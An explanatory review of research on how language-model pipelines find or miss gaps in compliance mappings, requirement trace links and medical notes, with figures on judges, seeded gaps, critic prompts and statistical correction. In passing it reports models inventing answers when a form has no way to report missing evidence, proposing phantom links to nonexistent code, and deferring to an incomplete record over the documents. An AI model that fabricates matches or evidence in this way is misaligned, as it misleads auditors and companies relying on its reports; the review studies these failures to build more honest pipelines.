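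In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the model has no complete copy to compare against. They built 500 pairs of medical notes. In 298 pairs, one note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. *LLM judges*, models that check another model's output, scored each note against the transcript. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score 50% of the time. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

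Better wording, voting and automatic prompt tuning did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. A compliance reviewer has an advantage because the regulation already lists what to look for.

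Planting an omission was also difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed review. Similarly, deleting a control creates a gap only if no other control meets the requirement.

Some models also report missing items whether or not anything is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed sets of acceptable answers that lacked two members. They recovered the missing members only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about 1.1 additions per set when nothing was missing. GPT-5.1 had higher detection rates, but its detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate on one of two tests and lower on the other.

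### How an incomplete record hides a gap

Reviewers often work from official lists, which have gaps too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when such a list conflicts with the documents. They used 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another, and wrote answers that cited the old standard as if it were still current. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

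Some prompts included a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the links from this record, so it wrongly listed the old standard as "in force" in 24 of the 48 cases. An error counted as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the one cited. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With record: "in force" | With record: "no replacement recorded" | With record, labelled an unverified note | With record and a warning that it is incomplete |
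|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. The result held when Shah and colleagues deleted a second random set of links, although half of those links were also in the first set. Across the 36 different links, the catch rate fell by 31 percentage points for Claude, 61 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 81 for Gemini.

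In the third column of results, the statement "No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges caught far fewer errors than they did from the documents alone. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that no replacement existed. A compliance tool could make the same mistake if its register still lists a control as active after a newer policy in the same folder has withdrawn it.

Shah and colleagues offer three possible reasons why an official-looking record has this effect. The judges may trust it because nothing in the prompt suggests that it is incomplete. They may also find a short, explicit line easier to use than two abstracts they have to compare. Or they may treat the status as part of the question instead of as evidence to check.

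The results with the warnings support the first explanation for the three larger models. The line was just as short and prominent, but the models recovered most of the catches they had lost. False alarms also returned. The researchers measured these with 48 decoys, in which a newer standard had updated an older one without replacing it. From the documents alone, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 decoys. With the record, Claude flagged 4 and the others none. With the warning added, GPT-5.5 flagged 8, Claude 7 and Gemini 6. The models apparently switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, instead of weighing the two in each case.

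The models made no comment on nearly all the errors they missed. The answer format explains part of this for Gemini. When the researchers added a code for a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors. Gemma used it for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have caught them all. A company that tests its reviewer only with a complete register therefore learns little about whether the reviewer reads the evidence. False alarms matter just as much as missed errors. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 errors from the documents, but it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that were correct for the date in the question.

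The test covers one collection of technical standards, in which a new document usually resembles the one it replaces. When the two titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 errors using the documents alone, and Gemma caught only 2. Contracts and company policies may be harder, since an amendment can look nothing like the original.

### Planted flaws in policy evaluations

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a pipeline that checks whether a study reports enough evidence for its assumptions. The studies it checks compare changes in places with a policy to changes in places without one. One assumption is that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

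ARGUS checks 11 aspects of a study. For each one, it searches the paper for passages, discards the irrelevant ones and judges whether the rest are adequate. If none are relevant, it returns "unknown". The researchers wrote a short artificial study with evidence on all 11 aspects, then planted one flaw at a time. All the language model methods in the table used GPT-4o, an old model.

| Method | Flaws found, of 11 |
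|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2 (0.182) |
| ARGUS | 8 (0.727) |
| One prompt with the whole study | 9 (0.818) |
| A separate prompt for each aspect, with the whole study | 11 (1.000) |

None of the methods raised a false alarm on the flawless study. The test had only 11 flaws, so the 95% interval for ARGUS runs from about 43% to 90%, which is too wide to rank the three language model methods. The gap between ARGUS and the keyword method is clearer. The keyword method missed every flaw that the researchers introduced by rewriting a passage, because the flawed passage still contained the expected words.

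An earlier version of the test gave a detection rate of 100% because the planted sentences contained the phrases the detector looked for. The researchers fixed this, but they still wrote both the checklist and the flaws, so neither includes problems they didn't think of.

All three flaws that ARGUS missed were deletions. It found no relevant passage and returned "unknown" instead of reporting that evidence was missing. In a larger test with 33 flaws, it caught 89% of the rewritten passages but only 45% of the deletions. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the empty section directly, it flagged every deletion.

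Counting every "unknown" as a gap would have overstated the gaps in a trial on five real economics papers. ARGUS returned "unknown" for 22 of 55 assessments, but two human annotators had both found evidence in the paper for 19 of those 22. In these papers, "unknown" usually meant that the search had missed the evidence, whereas in the artificial study it usually meant that the evidence was gone.

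The search also caused false alarms. When it returned only loosely related passages, ARGUS rated the risk as high in 20 of 22 cases, nearly always because it considered the evidence missing. Of its 33 ratings overall, 25 were more severe than the annotators' and none was less severe. Changing the model can make false alarms more common. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every rewritten flaw in the larger test, but it also flagged the flawless version in 18 of 22 comparisons. The real papers came from general economics, so nobody has yet tested ARGUS on actual climate-policy evaluations.

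### Missing and thin categories of requirements

A specification can also lack a whole category of requirements. In *Ask the Peers*, Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of finding such gaps in software projects. They used 11 categories, such as security, usability and legal requirements, and removed requirements from some of them. Each method then ranked the categories from most to least likely to have a gap.

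The simplest method counts the project's requirements in a category, subtracts that number from the average in comparable projects, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If similar projects have six security requirements on average, with a standard deviation of two, a project with one scores 2.5.

The table gives AUROC, which is how often a category with a planted gap ranks above one without a gap. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers tested 88 projects with missing categories and 48 with thin ones, which had some requirements but fewer than similar projects normally have.

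| Method | Category missing | Category thin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, project text only | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1, with figures from similar projects | 0.880 | 0.639 |
| Counting | 0.875 | 0.732 |

GPT-5.1 scored at or below chance on all four datasets when it had to detect thin categories, meaning those with unusually few requirements, without figures from other projects. A project's text can show that it has one security requirement, but not how many are normal. With those figures, GPT-5.1 did about as well as simple counting at detecting missing categories, but worse than counting at detecting thin ones.

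The test favours methods that count requirements, because the researchers created every gap by reducing the number of requirements. The study doesn't cover conditions missing from within a requirement, such as "quarterly" in a rule about access reviews, which leave the count unchanged. Comparison with other projects also works poorly for subjects they rarely document. Legal requirements were the hardest category to recover, which is a drawback for compliance work.

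These methods rank categories, so one always comes first, even when the specification is complete. Parveen and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking to guide an analyst, not to decide whether a specification is complete. For the same reason, the study lacks the kind of false-alarm rate that a gap report needs.

### Links between requirements, documents and code

Engineers keep *trace links* that connect each requirement to the design or code that implements it. A wrong link can hide the fact that nothing implements a requirement, while a missing link can make an implemented requirement look like a gap.

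Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, checked 2,132 existing links between two levels of requirements for a car's fault codes by hand and found that 219 were invalid. A program that accepted every link would therefore be right 90% of the time. Claude 2, without examples in its prompt, was 90.6% accurate but identified only 2.5% of the invalid links.

Their own method, TVR, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet three valid and three invalid examples that resemble the link in question. With these, the model identified 93% of the invalid links. When the examples came only from requirements with a different kind of wording, it identified 75%, although its overall accuracy was still 97%.

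The researchers also used TVR to look for links that engineers had left out. Simple rules reduced the possible pairs to 1,919, and the model proposed links for 502 of them. A manual check confirmed 85.5% of the proposals. All 73 errors occurred because the model mistook a message in the trigger condition for the message that the requirement was about.

The 85.5% is the precision of the links the model proposed. Niu and colleagues did not check the 1,417 pairs it rejected. If 5% of those were real links, the model would have found about 86% of the missing links among the 1,919 pairs. If 20% were, it would have found only 60%. An engineer who assumed that none of the rejected pairs were real links could report many gaps that don't exist.

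Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, asked three models, all now outdated, to link passages of documentation to code in two open-source projects. Between 87% and 100% of the proposed links were right, but the models found only 47% to 75% of the true links. A tool that reported every passage without a link as undocumented or unimplemented could be wrong in many cases.

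Some of the wrong links were *phantom links*, which point to code that isn't on the supplied list. In one project, phantom links made up 31% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 150 wrong links over five runs, compared with 2% of GPT-4o's 56 and none of o3-mini's 38. For example, Claude linked a passage to a function that was mentioned in the documentation but not on the list. As with invented medical codes, a program can catch these by checking each name against the list. The more common error, inferring a relationship between real pieces of code from their similar names, was harder to catch.

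### Planted gaps in compliance checks

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues left three of their 26 requirements unmapped to record differences between standards, not controls that a company lacked. To test whether AspisAI finds missing evidence, the researchers planted three gaps in the records of a fictional energy company. The program found all three, and its results were correct in all 11 evaluations.

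Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. The paper acknowledges that the same author created the gaps, the rules and the expected answers. The program that found the gaps is a set of fixed rules, not a language model. It treats a condition as failed if nobody supplied the relevant value, so it can detect missing evidence only for conditions that somebody wrote down in advance.

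Further tests exposed two weaknesses. In numeric comparisons, the program doesn't distinguish a missing figure from a bad one, so a company that never measured its encryption looks the same as one that encrypts too little. It also accepts without proof a company's statement that a control exists. On outside data, the program found two gaps in a real open-source project: unresolved vulnerabilities and unsigned releases. But the evidence came from an automated security scorecard, so this mostly tested whether the program could translate existing findings into compliance terms.

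AspisAI can also use a language model to propose mappings between standards. It accepts only proposals that are consistent with NIST's published references and marks the rest as probable hallucinations. This should stop many invented links, but a correct mapping could also fail the check if NIST's list omits it.

People who map frameworks by hand do report gaps. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan, 2025) compares the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, with a widely used catalogue of defences against cyberattacks. It maps 41 of the 44 enterprise defences to a requirement in the law and leaves three unmatched: user training, threat intelligence and a separate communication channel for emergencies.

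In the opposite direction, three of the law's requirements had no matching defence: data minimisation, data erasure and vulnerability coordination. A tool that reported only the 93% of defences with a match would not have shown this. Even the human mapping may hide gaps, because the researchers' instructions were to use the broad requirement for confidentiality, integrity and availability whenever no other requirement suited a defence. A category that broad can include defences that don't really fit any requirement.

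### How one accepted mapping spreads

A wrong link does more damage if other links depend on it. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen on two EU-funded compliance platforms, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE. Both store links between related questions in different regulations and standards. Some of these links come from people, and others are AI suggestions that a user has accepted.

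When a user answers a question, the platform copies the answer and its supporting document to every question connected to that one, directly or through other questions. In one example, a user answers "yes" when asked whether a risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The platform copies both to three further questions, the last of which asks whether the company's products are free of known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of three product components, the evidence is inadequate for all four answers.

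Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of answers that one action produces as

A ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

where F is the number of frameworks in use and k is the average number of related questions in each other framework. With four frameworks and k = 3, one answer becomes ten.

Long chains are risky even when each link looks reasonable, because related questions can need different evidence. If each link in the four-question example had an independent 90% chance of being valid, the whole chain from the first question to the last would be valid only 73% of the time. The platforms also copy the answer "no", so a false gap could spread the same way.

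The researchers argue for this effect but did not count how many answers had spread in practice or how many of those were wrong. They inspected the code of the two platforms, which they help to develop, and rated 11 commercial products from public descriptions.

They propose five measurements that the platforms' operators could make, using data such as that from CYBERFORT's 43 client companies. These include the share of favourable answers, the time users spend on each answer and the number of answers that rely on the same document. These figures could reveal careless approval, but they can't show how many gaps the platform hides. A high share of "yes" answers could mean that users are too optimistic or that the companies comply. To tell the difference, somebody would have to compare the answers with the actual controls.

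Medicine has a partial count of this kind. Fox and colleagues cite their own audit of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. They also found that none of the thresholds set on their planted omissions worked unchanged on these real notes. It is still unknown how many real gaps deployed compliance tools miss, how many of the gaps they report are false, and how often a human reviewer corrects either error.

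## Building a pipeline that reports gaps honestly

A pipeline that reports gaps honestly starts with a written criterion for a match. It then searches the catalogue, tests each candidate against the criterion and reports whether anything matches. The company also needs a second review and a way to measure how many gaps the pipeline wrongly reports as matches. Researchers have tested several of these parts, mostly on other tasks, but the recommendation to combine them is an inference.

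| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Write the criterion | Tested in database matching, alongside other changes |
| Search the catalogue or read all of it | Tested on links between requirements and code |
| Check one condition at a time | Tested on financial tables and medical notes |
| Require a quotation for each condition | Inferred |
| Give one of four verdicts | Inferred from tests of escape options |
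| Hide the first verdict from the reviewer | Tested on fault reports, with mixed results |
| Plant gaps and correct the count | Standard statistics; use on gap reports is inferred |
| Sample accepted matches as well as gaps | Inferred |

### From the criterion to a verdict

The criterion should list the conditions in each requirement and mark the essential ones. For "review access every quarter", the conditions might be that somebody reviews access rights, that this happens at least quarterly, and that the review covers all accounts. If the first two are essential, a yearly review is not a match, and a quarterly review that omits suppliers' accounts is a partial match.

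With only 50 controls, the model can read the whole catalogue without a search. Larger catalogues need a search, and later steps cannot recover any control the search misses. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, retrieved the 20 most similar code files for each requirement in three software projects. These shortlists contained 80.5%, 53.1% and 44.8% of the true links. If the company's search missed the right control for 10% of its 160 covered requirements, even a perfect checker would report 16 false gaps.

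Banerjee and colleagues also gave GPT-5 all the code at once. When they told it to prefer false links to missed ones, it found 80.9% of the true links on average, but only 17.8% of the links it proposed were right.

The wording of the search query matters too. In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) matched cells in financial tables to a catalogue of accounting concepts. Searching with the raw cell and its context put the right concept in the top ten 24% of the time. Searching with the concept's own name and definition put it there every time, so the index was not the problem. Their method has a model write several possible readings of the cell, leaving unknown details blank, and searches with all of them. The right concept then came first 18.5% of the time, up from 4.1%.

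Before judging whether a candidate meets a condition, the model should copy the sentence from it that bears on that condition. A program can then confirm that the control exists and contains that sentence. Programs can be much better than models at such mechanical checks. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed rules caught all 27 defects planted in manuscripts and their supporting files, while a single general prompt to a language model caught 11. The rules covered the same classes of defect as the test, so the result doesn't show how they handle unexpected ones. Even a genuine quotation can fail to meet the condition, as a sentence about yearly reviews would.

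The pipeline should give the model the company's policies as well as its register of controls, because Shah and colleagues found that an incomplete record can make models miss what the documents show.

Ma and colleagues have a model judge each aspect of a candidate as supported, unsupported or unknown. The candidate's score is the share of its known aspects that are supported. This is useful for ranking, but a candidate with one supported aspect and three unknown ones gets a perfect score. The pipeline therefore needs to resolve every aspect as supported or unsupported before accepting a match.

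Several controls may also meet a requirement together when none meets it alone. One use case in Banerjee and colleagues' data has true links to six code files, and methods that judged each file separately found two of them. If one control covers staff accounts and another covers suppliers' accounts, the pipeline should test them together before it reports a partial match.

The pipeline then gives one of four verdicts:

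- **Matched:** one or more controls meet every condition.
- **Partly matched:** a control meets the essential conditions but fails another, which the record names.
- **Nothing matches:** the pipeline covered the whole catalogue, and every control fails an essential condition.
- **Undetermined:** the evidence is missing or unclear, the search was incomplete, or the model refused or returned unreadable output.

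The output schema must permit all four, because in Usman's tests GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time a form had no way to report missing evidence. If a search produced only a shortlist, the verdict should be "undetermined" unless the company has measured how often the search misses the right entry and found that rate acceptable.

### What the output record should contain

Here is a possible record for the access requirement:

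| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Review access rights every quarter |
| Verdict | Nothing matches |
| Scope searched | All 50 controls, March version of the catalogue |
| Nearest rejected candidate | Yearly access review |
| Quoted evidence | "Managers review access rights once a year" |
| Reason for rejecting it | Fails an essential condition: at least quarterly |
| Model and prompt version | Matcher 3, prompt 12 |
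| Review status | Awaiting second review |

An engineer can check the most likely objection to this gap by reading one control. The engineer can also find a possible fix in the record, which is to hold the existing review more often. For a "matched" verdict, the same fields would contain the accepted control and a quotation for each condition.

In *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability*, Essam, Wael and colleagues (2026) built a similar record for links between car requirements, components and tests. Each link has a confidence score, a justification, the name of the agent that created it and a status such as "pending" or "conflict". Their system finds gaps by listing requirements that have no link of the expected type. A requirement can appear on that list because nothing meets it or because the pipeline failed to process it, and the list doesn't show which. Keeping a separate record of each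 "nothing matches" verdict avoids this problem.

*Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that attaches log entries and policy clauses to each gap it reports. After a simulated password-guessing attack, the pipeline reported that the company's policy allowed too many failed logins before locking an account. The researchers tested one incident with GPT-4o and did not measure accuracy, so the prototype shows only that a model can produce such records.

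A good record is useless if its contents don't reach the final report. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A second model scored its conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but none of these categories suited an error in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The second model described such errors in written notes on 114 conversations, 113 of which lost points for "brand voice". None of the 114 failed the automatic quality gate, because it checked only for crashes and a few fixed rules. A matching pipeline could make the same mistake if it writes "partly matched" in a comment but its coverage report checks only whether the control field is empty.

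### Choosing from a list or checking each candidate

The model can choose from a list that includes "none of these", or answer yes or no about each control separately. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on eight datasets of products, films and publications. Each test had 400 records, 100 of them without a match, and ten candidates per record. GPT-4o mini averaged an F1 score of 82% when choosing from the list and 68% when answering separate questions. Results varied with the position of the right record in the list. GPT-4o mini's score rose to 86% when a smaller model first narrowed the list to four candidates.

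These models are old, and the scores do not show how often a record without a match got a forced fit. The task also favours choosing one candidate over asking about each separately. Each record has at most one match, so a single choice can produce at most one wrong link per record, while separate questions can produce ten. A security requirement may have several valid controls, and a single choice would leave out all but one.

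Separate questions do allow a model to reject everything, but small error rates add up, as they do in record linkage. If it wrongly accepts 2% of non-matching controls, 50 independent checks give a 64% chance of at least one spurious match for a requirement that no control meets:

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

To hold the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 50 checks to 5%, the model can wrongly accept only about 0.1% of non-matching controls. This limit is safe even if the errors are not independent, since 50 chances of 0.1% add up to at most 5%.

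The controls nearest to the requirement have much higher error rates. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered yes or no about each of the 20 shortlisted files. Their counts imply that it accepted 12% to 16% of the files without a true link, depending on the project. Even at 12%, three independent checks would give a 32% chance of at least one spurious match.

A reasonable compromise is to let the model pick a few candidates from the list, with "none" allowed, and then test each one against the written criterion. The company should measure the error rate of the whole procedure, because Munot found that asking separate yes-or-no questions usually identified the exact set of correct choices less often than asking the model to choose from a list.

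### Second reviewers and critic prompts

A second model may repeat the first model's mistake if it sees the first model's conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) planted faults in a simulated supply chain run by six agents. Each agent filed a report that could name the step where it thought the fault began. A different model, acting as auditor, then had to find the true step.

When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from their reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Arslan then removed only the line with each agent's suspected step:

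| Did any agent name the right step? | Auditor right, line included | Auditor right, line removed |
|---|---|---|
| No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |

By these figures, hiding the conclusions improves accuracy overall if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time. Stronger auditors showed the effect too. In a smaller sample of cases where none of these agents had named the right step, removing the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second simulation, which modeled a software company's tools, removing correct suggestions did not detectably reduce accuracy.

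Arslan also reports that the auditor accused no one in 7,996 cases where no agent had raised an alarm, and concludes that the auditor finds almost nothing by itself. But none of those cases contained a fault, so accusing no one was correct. Better evidence that the auditor relays agents' errors comes from cases with no fault in which an agent had raised a false alarm. The auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% or 63% of these, depending on which model ran the agents.

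For a matching pipeline, this suggests giving the reviewer the requirement, the criterion and the full text of the control, but not the first model's verdict. Withholding the verdict is easy if the pipeline stores evidence and conclusions in separate fields, as Arslan recommends. If the two verdicts differ, the pipeline marks the item "undetermined" and sends it to a person. If the first model is usually right, however, the company should test whether hiding its verdict helps.

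A critic prompt asks a model to look for errors in an existing answer. Banerjee and colleagues had one agent propose links generously, a critic look for false ones and a third agent revise the list. They also tested a debate, in which one agent argues for links, another argues against them and a third decides. Across the three projects, the totals were:

| Method | True links kept | False links kept |
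|---|---|---|
| Generous proposals | 788 | 3,971 |
| With a critic | 640 | 2,015 |
| With a debate | 682 | 2,380 |

The critic step removed about half of the false links and 19% of the true ones. If a requirement loses its only true link, the company gets a false gap report. Critics that examine only proposed links also cannot find missing ones, and the review step in Korini and Bizer's schema matcher has the same limit. A company could add a second critic that searches for a control to meet the requirement behind each reported gap. This suggestion is an inference from the debate results, as none of these studies tested such a critic on gap reports.

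### Measuring forced fits with seeded gaps

To create a *seeded gap*, the company takes a requirement with known controls and deletes those controls from a copy of the catalogue. It then runs the whole pipeline, including the search. The right verdict is "nothing matches", and any accepted control is a forced fit. The company also runs the same requirements with the controls restored, to measure how often the pipeline wrongly reports that nothing matches.

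A person should check each seeded gap first, because another control may still meet the requirement. Deleting one control can open several gaps, for instance if encrypted backups were the only control for four requirements. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), a defect planted in a trading record also broke a second rule, and the original answer key penalised auditors that correctly reported the second violation.

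If the pipeline forces no fits on 60 seeds, its true forced-fit rate on such items is below about 5% with 95% confidence, because a pipeline with a 5% rate would pass all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). After a perfect run, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeds. If the pipeline forces three fits in 60, the rate could be as high as 12%.

These limits assume independent seeds. With only 50 controls, some of the 60 seeds must share a deletion, and a model that misses one gap may miss the others for the same reason. Deleting many controls at once also removes the near misses that make the task difficult, so deleting a few at a time over several runs is better.

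Seeded gaps can be easier to detect than real ones because deletion removes the control completely. With a real gap, there may be a control that falls slightly short, or another policy may mention the subject. Fox and colleagues found that such traces make omissions harder to detect when models check medical notes for missing facts. The best of their eight basic judge designs scored the flawed note below the complete one 69% of the time when the fact was entirely missing. This fell to 61% when a fragment remained and to 53%, close to chance, when the note still stated the fact elsewhere.

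Seeds can also be harder than real gaps. They come from subjects the company already covers, so deleting the quarterly review of staff accounts may leave a very similar review of suppliers' accounts. A real gap may concern a subject that no control mentions, such as visitor badges. The company should include both seeds and real gaps and report their results separately. It can also compare how similar the nearest rejected candidates are for seeds and for confirmed real gaps. If they are much less similar for seeds, the test is probably too easy.

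### Correcting the number of gaps

Suppose the pipeline catches 60% of the seeded gaps and wrongly reports no match for 5% of the intact requirements. If the same rates hold for the 200 requirements, 40 of which are real gaps, it will report 24 of those gaps and wrongly report 8 of the 160 covered requirements. The report will list 32 gaps, and the 168 requirements it marks as covered will include 16 real gaps.

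The reported gap rate is 16%, but the company can estimate the true rate. If that rate is g, then

reported rate = 0.60 × g + 0.05 × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives

g = (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the verdicts of language models. The correction recovers the number of gaps, 40 out of 200, but doesn't identify them. An engineer with the report still can't tell which 16 of the 168 requirements marked "covered" are uncovered.

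The estimate can be very imprecise. If the two error rates come from 60 seeds and 60 intact requirements, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 33%, or 10 to 66 gaps. With the same 120 test items, the interval would be shortest with about 77 intact requirements and 43 seeds, because most requirements have a control and so an error in the false no-match rate affects the estimate more than an error in the other rate. The simple formula requires every item to be either a match or a gap, so the company must first resolve the undetermined ones. Lee and colleagues describe an extension to more than two categories.

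The correction also assumes that the test items resemble the real ones. If the pipeline finds 60% of seeds but only 40% of real gaps, the same report would mean a gap rate of 31%, or 63 gaps instead of 40. If the false no-match rate is really 12% for a new regulation, the estimate falls to 8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends using the same sampling process for the items people check as for the rest.

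*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can fail badly when it uses error rates measured elsewhere. The correction's denominator, here 0.55, measures how well a judge separates the two classes, and a small denominator magnifies every error. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both could reverse which model appeared more accurate.

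A related problem is that most reported gaps can be false when real gaps are rare. If only two of the 200 requirements had no control, the pipeline would report about one of them along with ten false gaps. According to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), corrected counts become meaningless when only about one item in a thousand is a true case, unless there are almost no false positives.

The correction also fails for a pipeline that never reports a gap. Its no-match recall and false no-match rate are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with the ordering agent. Its quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 distinct defects, so they could not have calculated the defect rate from the gate's output.

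### What people should check

Reviewers may concentrate on reported gaps because each one requires someone to act. Checking all 32 would remove the eight false gaps but find none of the 16 hidden ones. A random sample of 30 from the 168 accepted matches would have a 96% chance of including at least one hidden gap. It would also reveal requirements linked to the wrong control, which are not included in the gap correction.

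*Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives similar advice for language models that use a code analyser to find software vulnerabilities. It recommends checking the analyser's guarantees of safety more carefully than its alarms, in a separate step outside the main prompt. An accepted match is also a guarantee, since it implies that nobody needs to act. The paper's evidence comes from isolated functions in two programming languages, so applying it to compliance is an inference.

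The company can also check matches that have low confidence or that reviewers disagree on. It should keep these separate from the random sample, because including extra suspicious cases would make hidden gaps look more common than they are.

Accepting only links with high confidence reduces the work but creates false gaps. Essam and colleagues varied the confidence needed to create a link in five car projects:

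| Confidence needed | Created links that were right | True links found | Links for a person to check, per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 89% | 63 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 82% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 34% | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, almost every link is right and nobody has to check any, but two-thirds of the true links are missing. A conformal threshold could limit either wrong links or missing links to a stated rate.

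Rewarding high coverage makes all of this harder. When Essam and colleagues switched off their checks for conflicting links, the system reported 100% completeness, compared with 34% with every check on. The first figure is high partly because a system that doesn't look for conflicts has none to count. A manager who judged the system by completeness would still have reason to leave the checks off.

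The company has the same incentive. A pipeline that never rejects a requirement reports 100% coverage, while the one with 60% no-match recall reports 84%. If a forced fit still counts four times as much as a false no-match, the first pipeline's errors total 160 points and the second's total 72, but a team rewarded for coverage would choose the first. Rewarding teams for results on seeded gaps and intact requirements, using the same weights, would favour the second.
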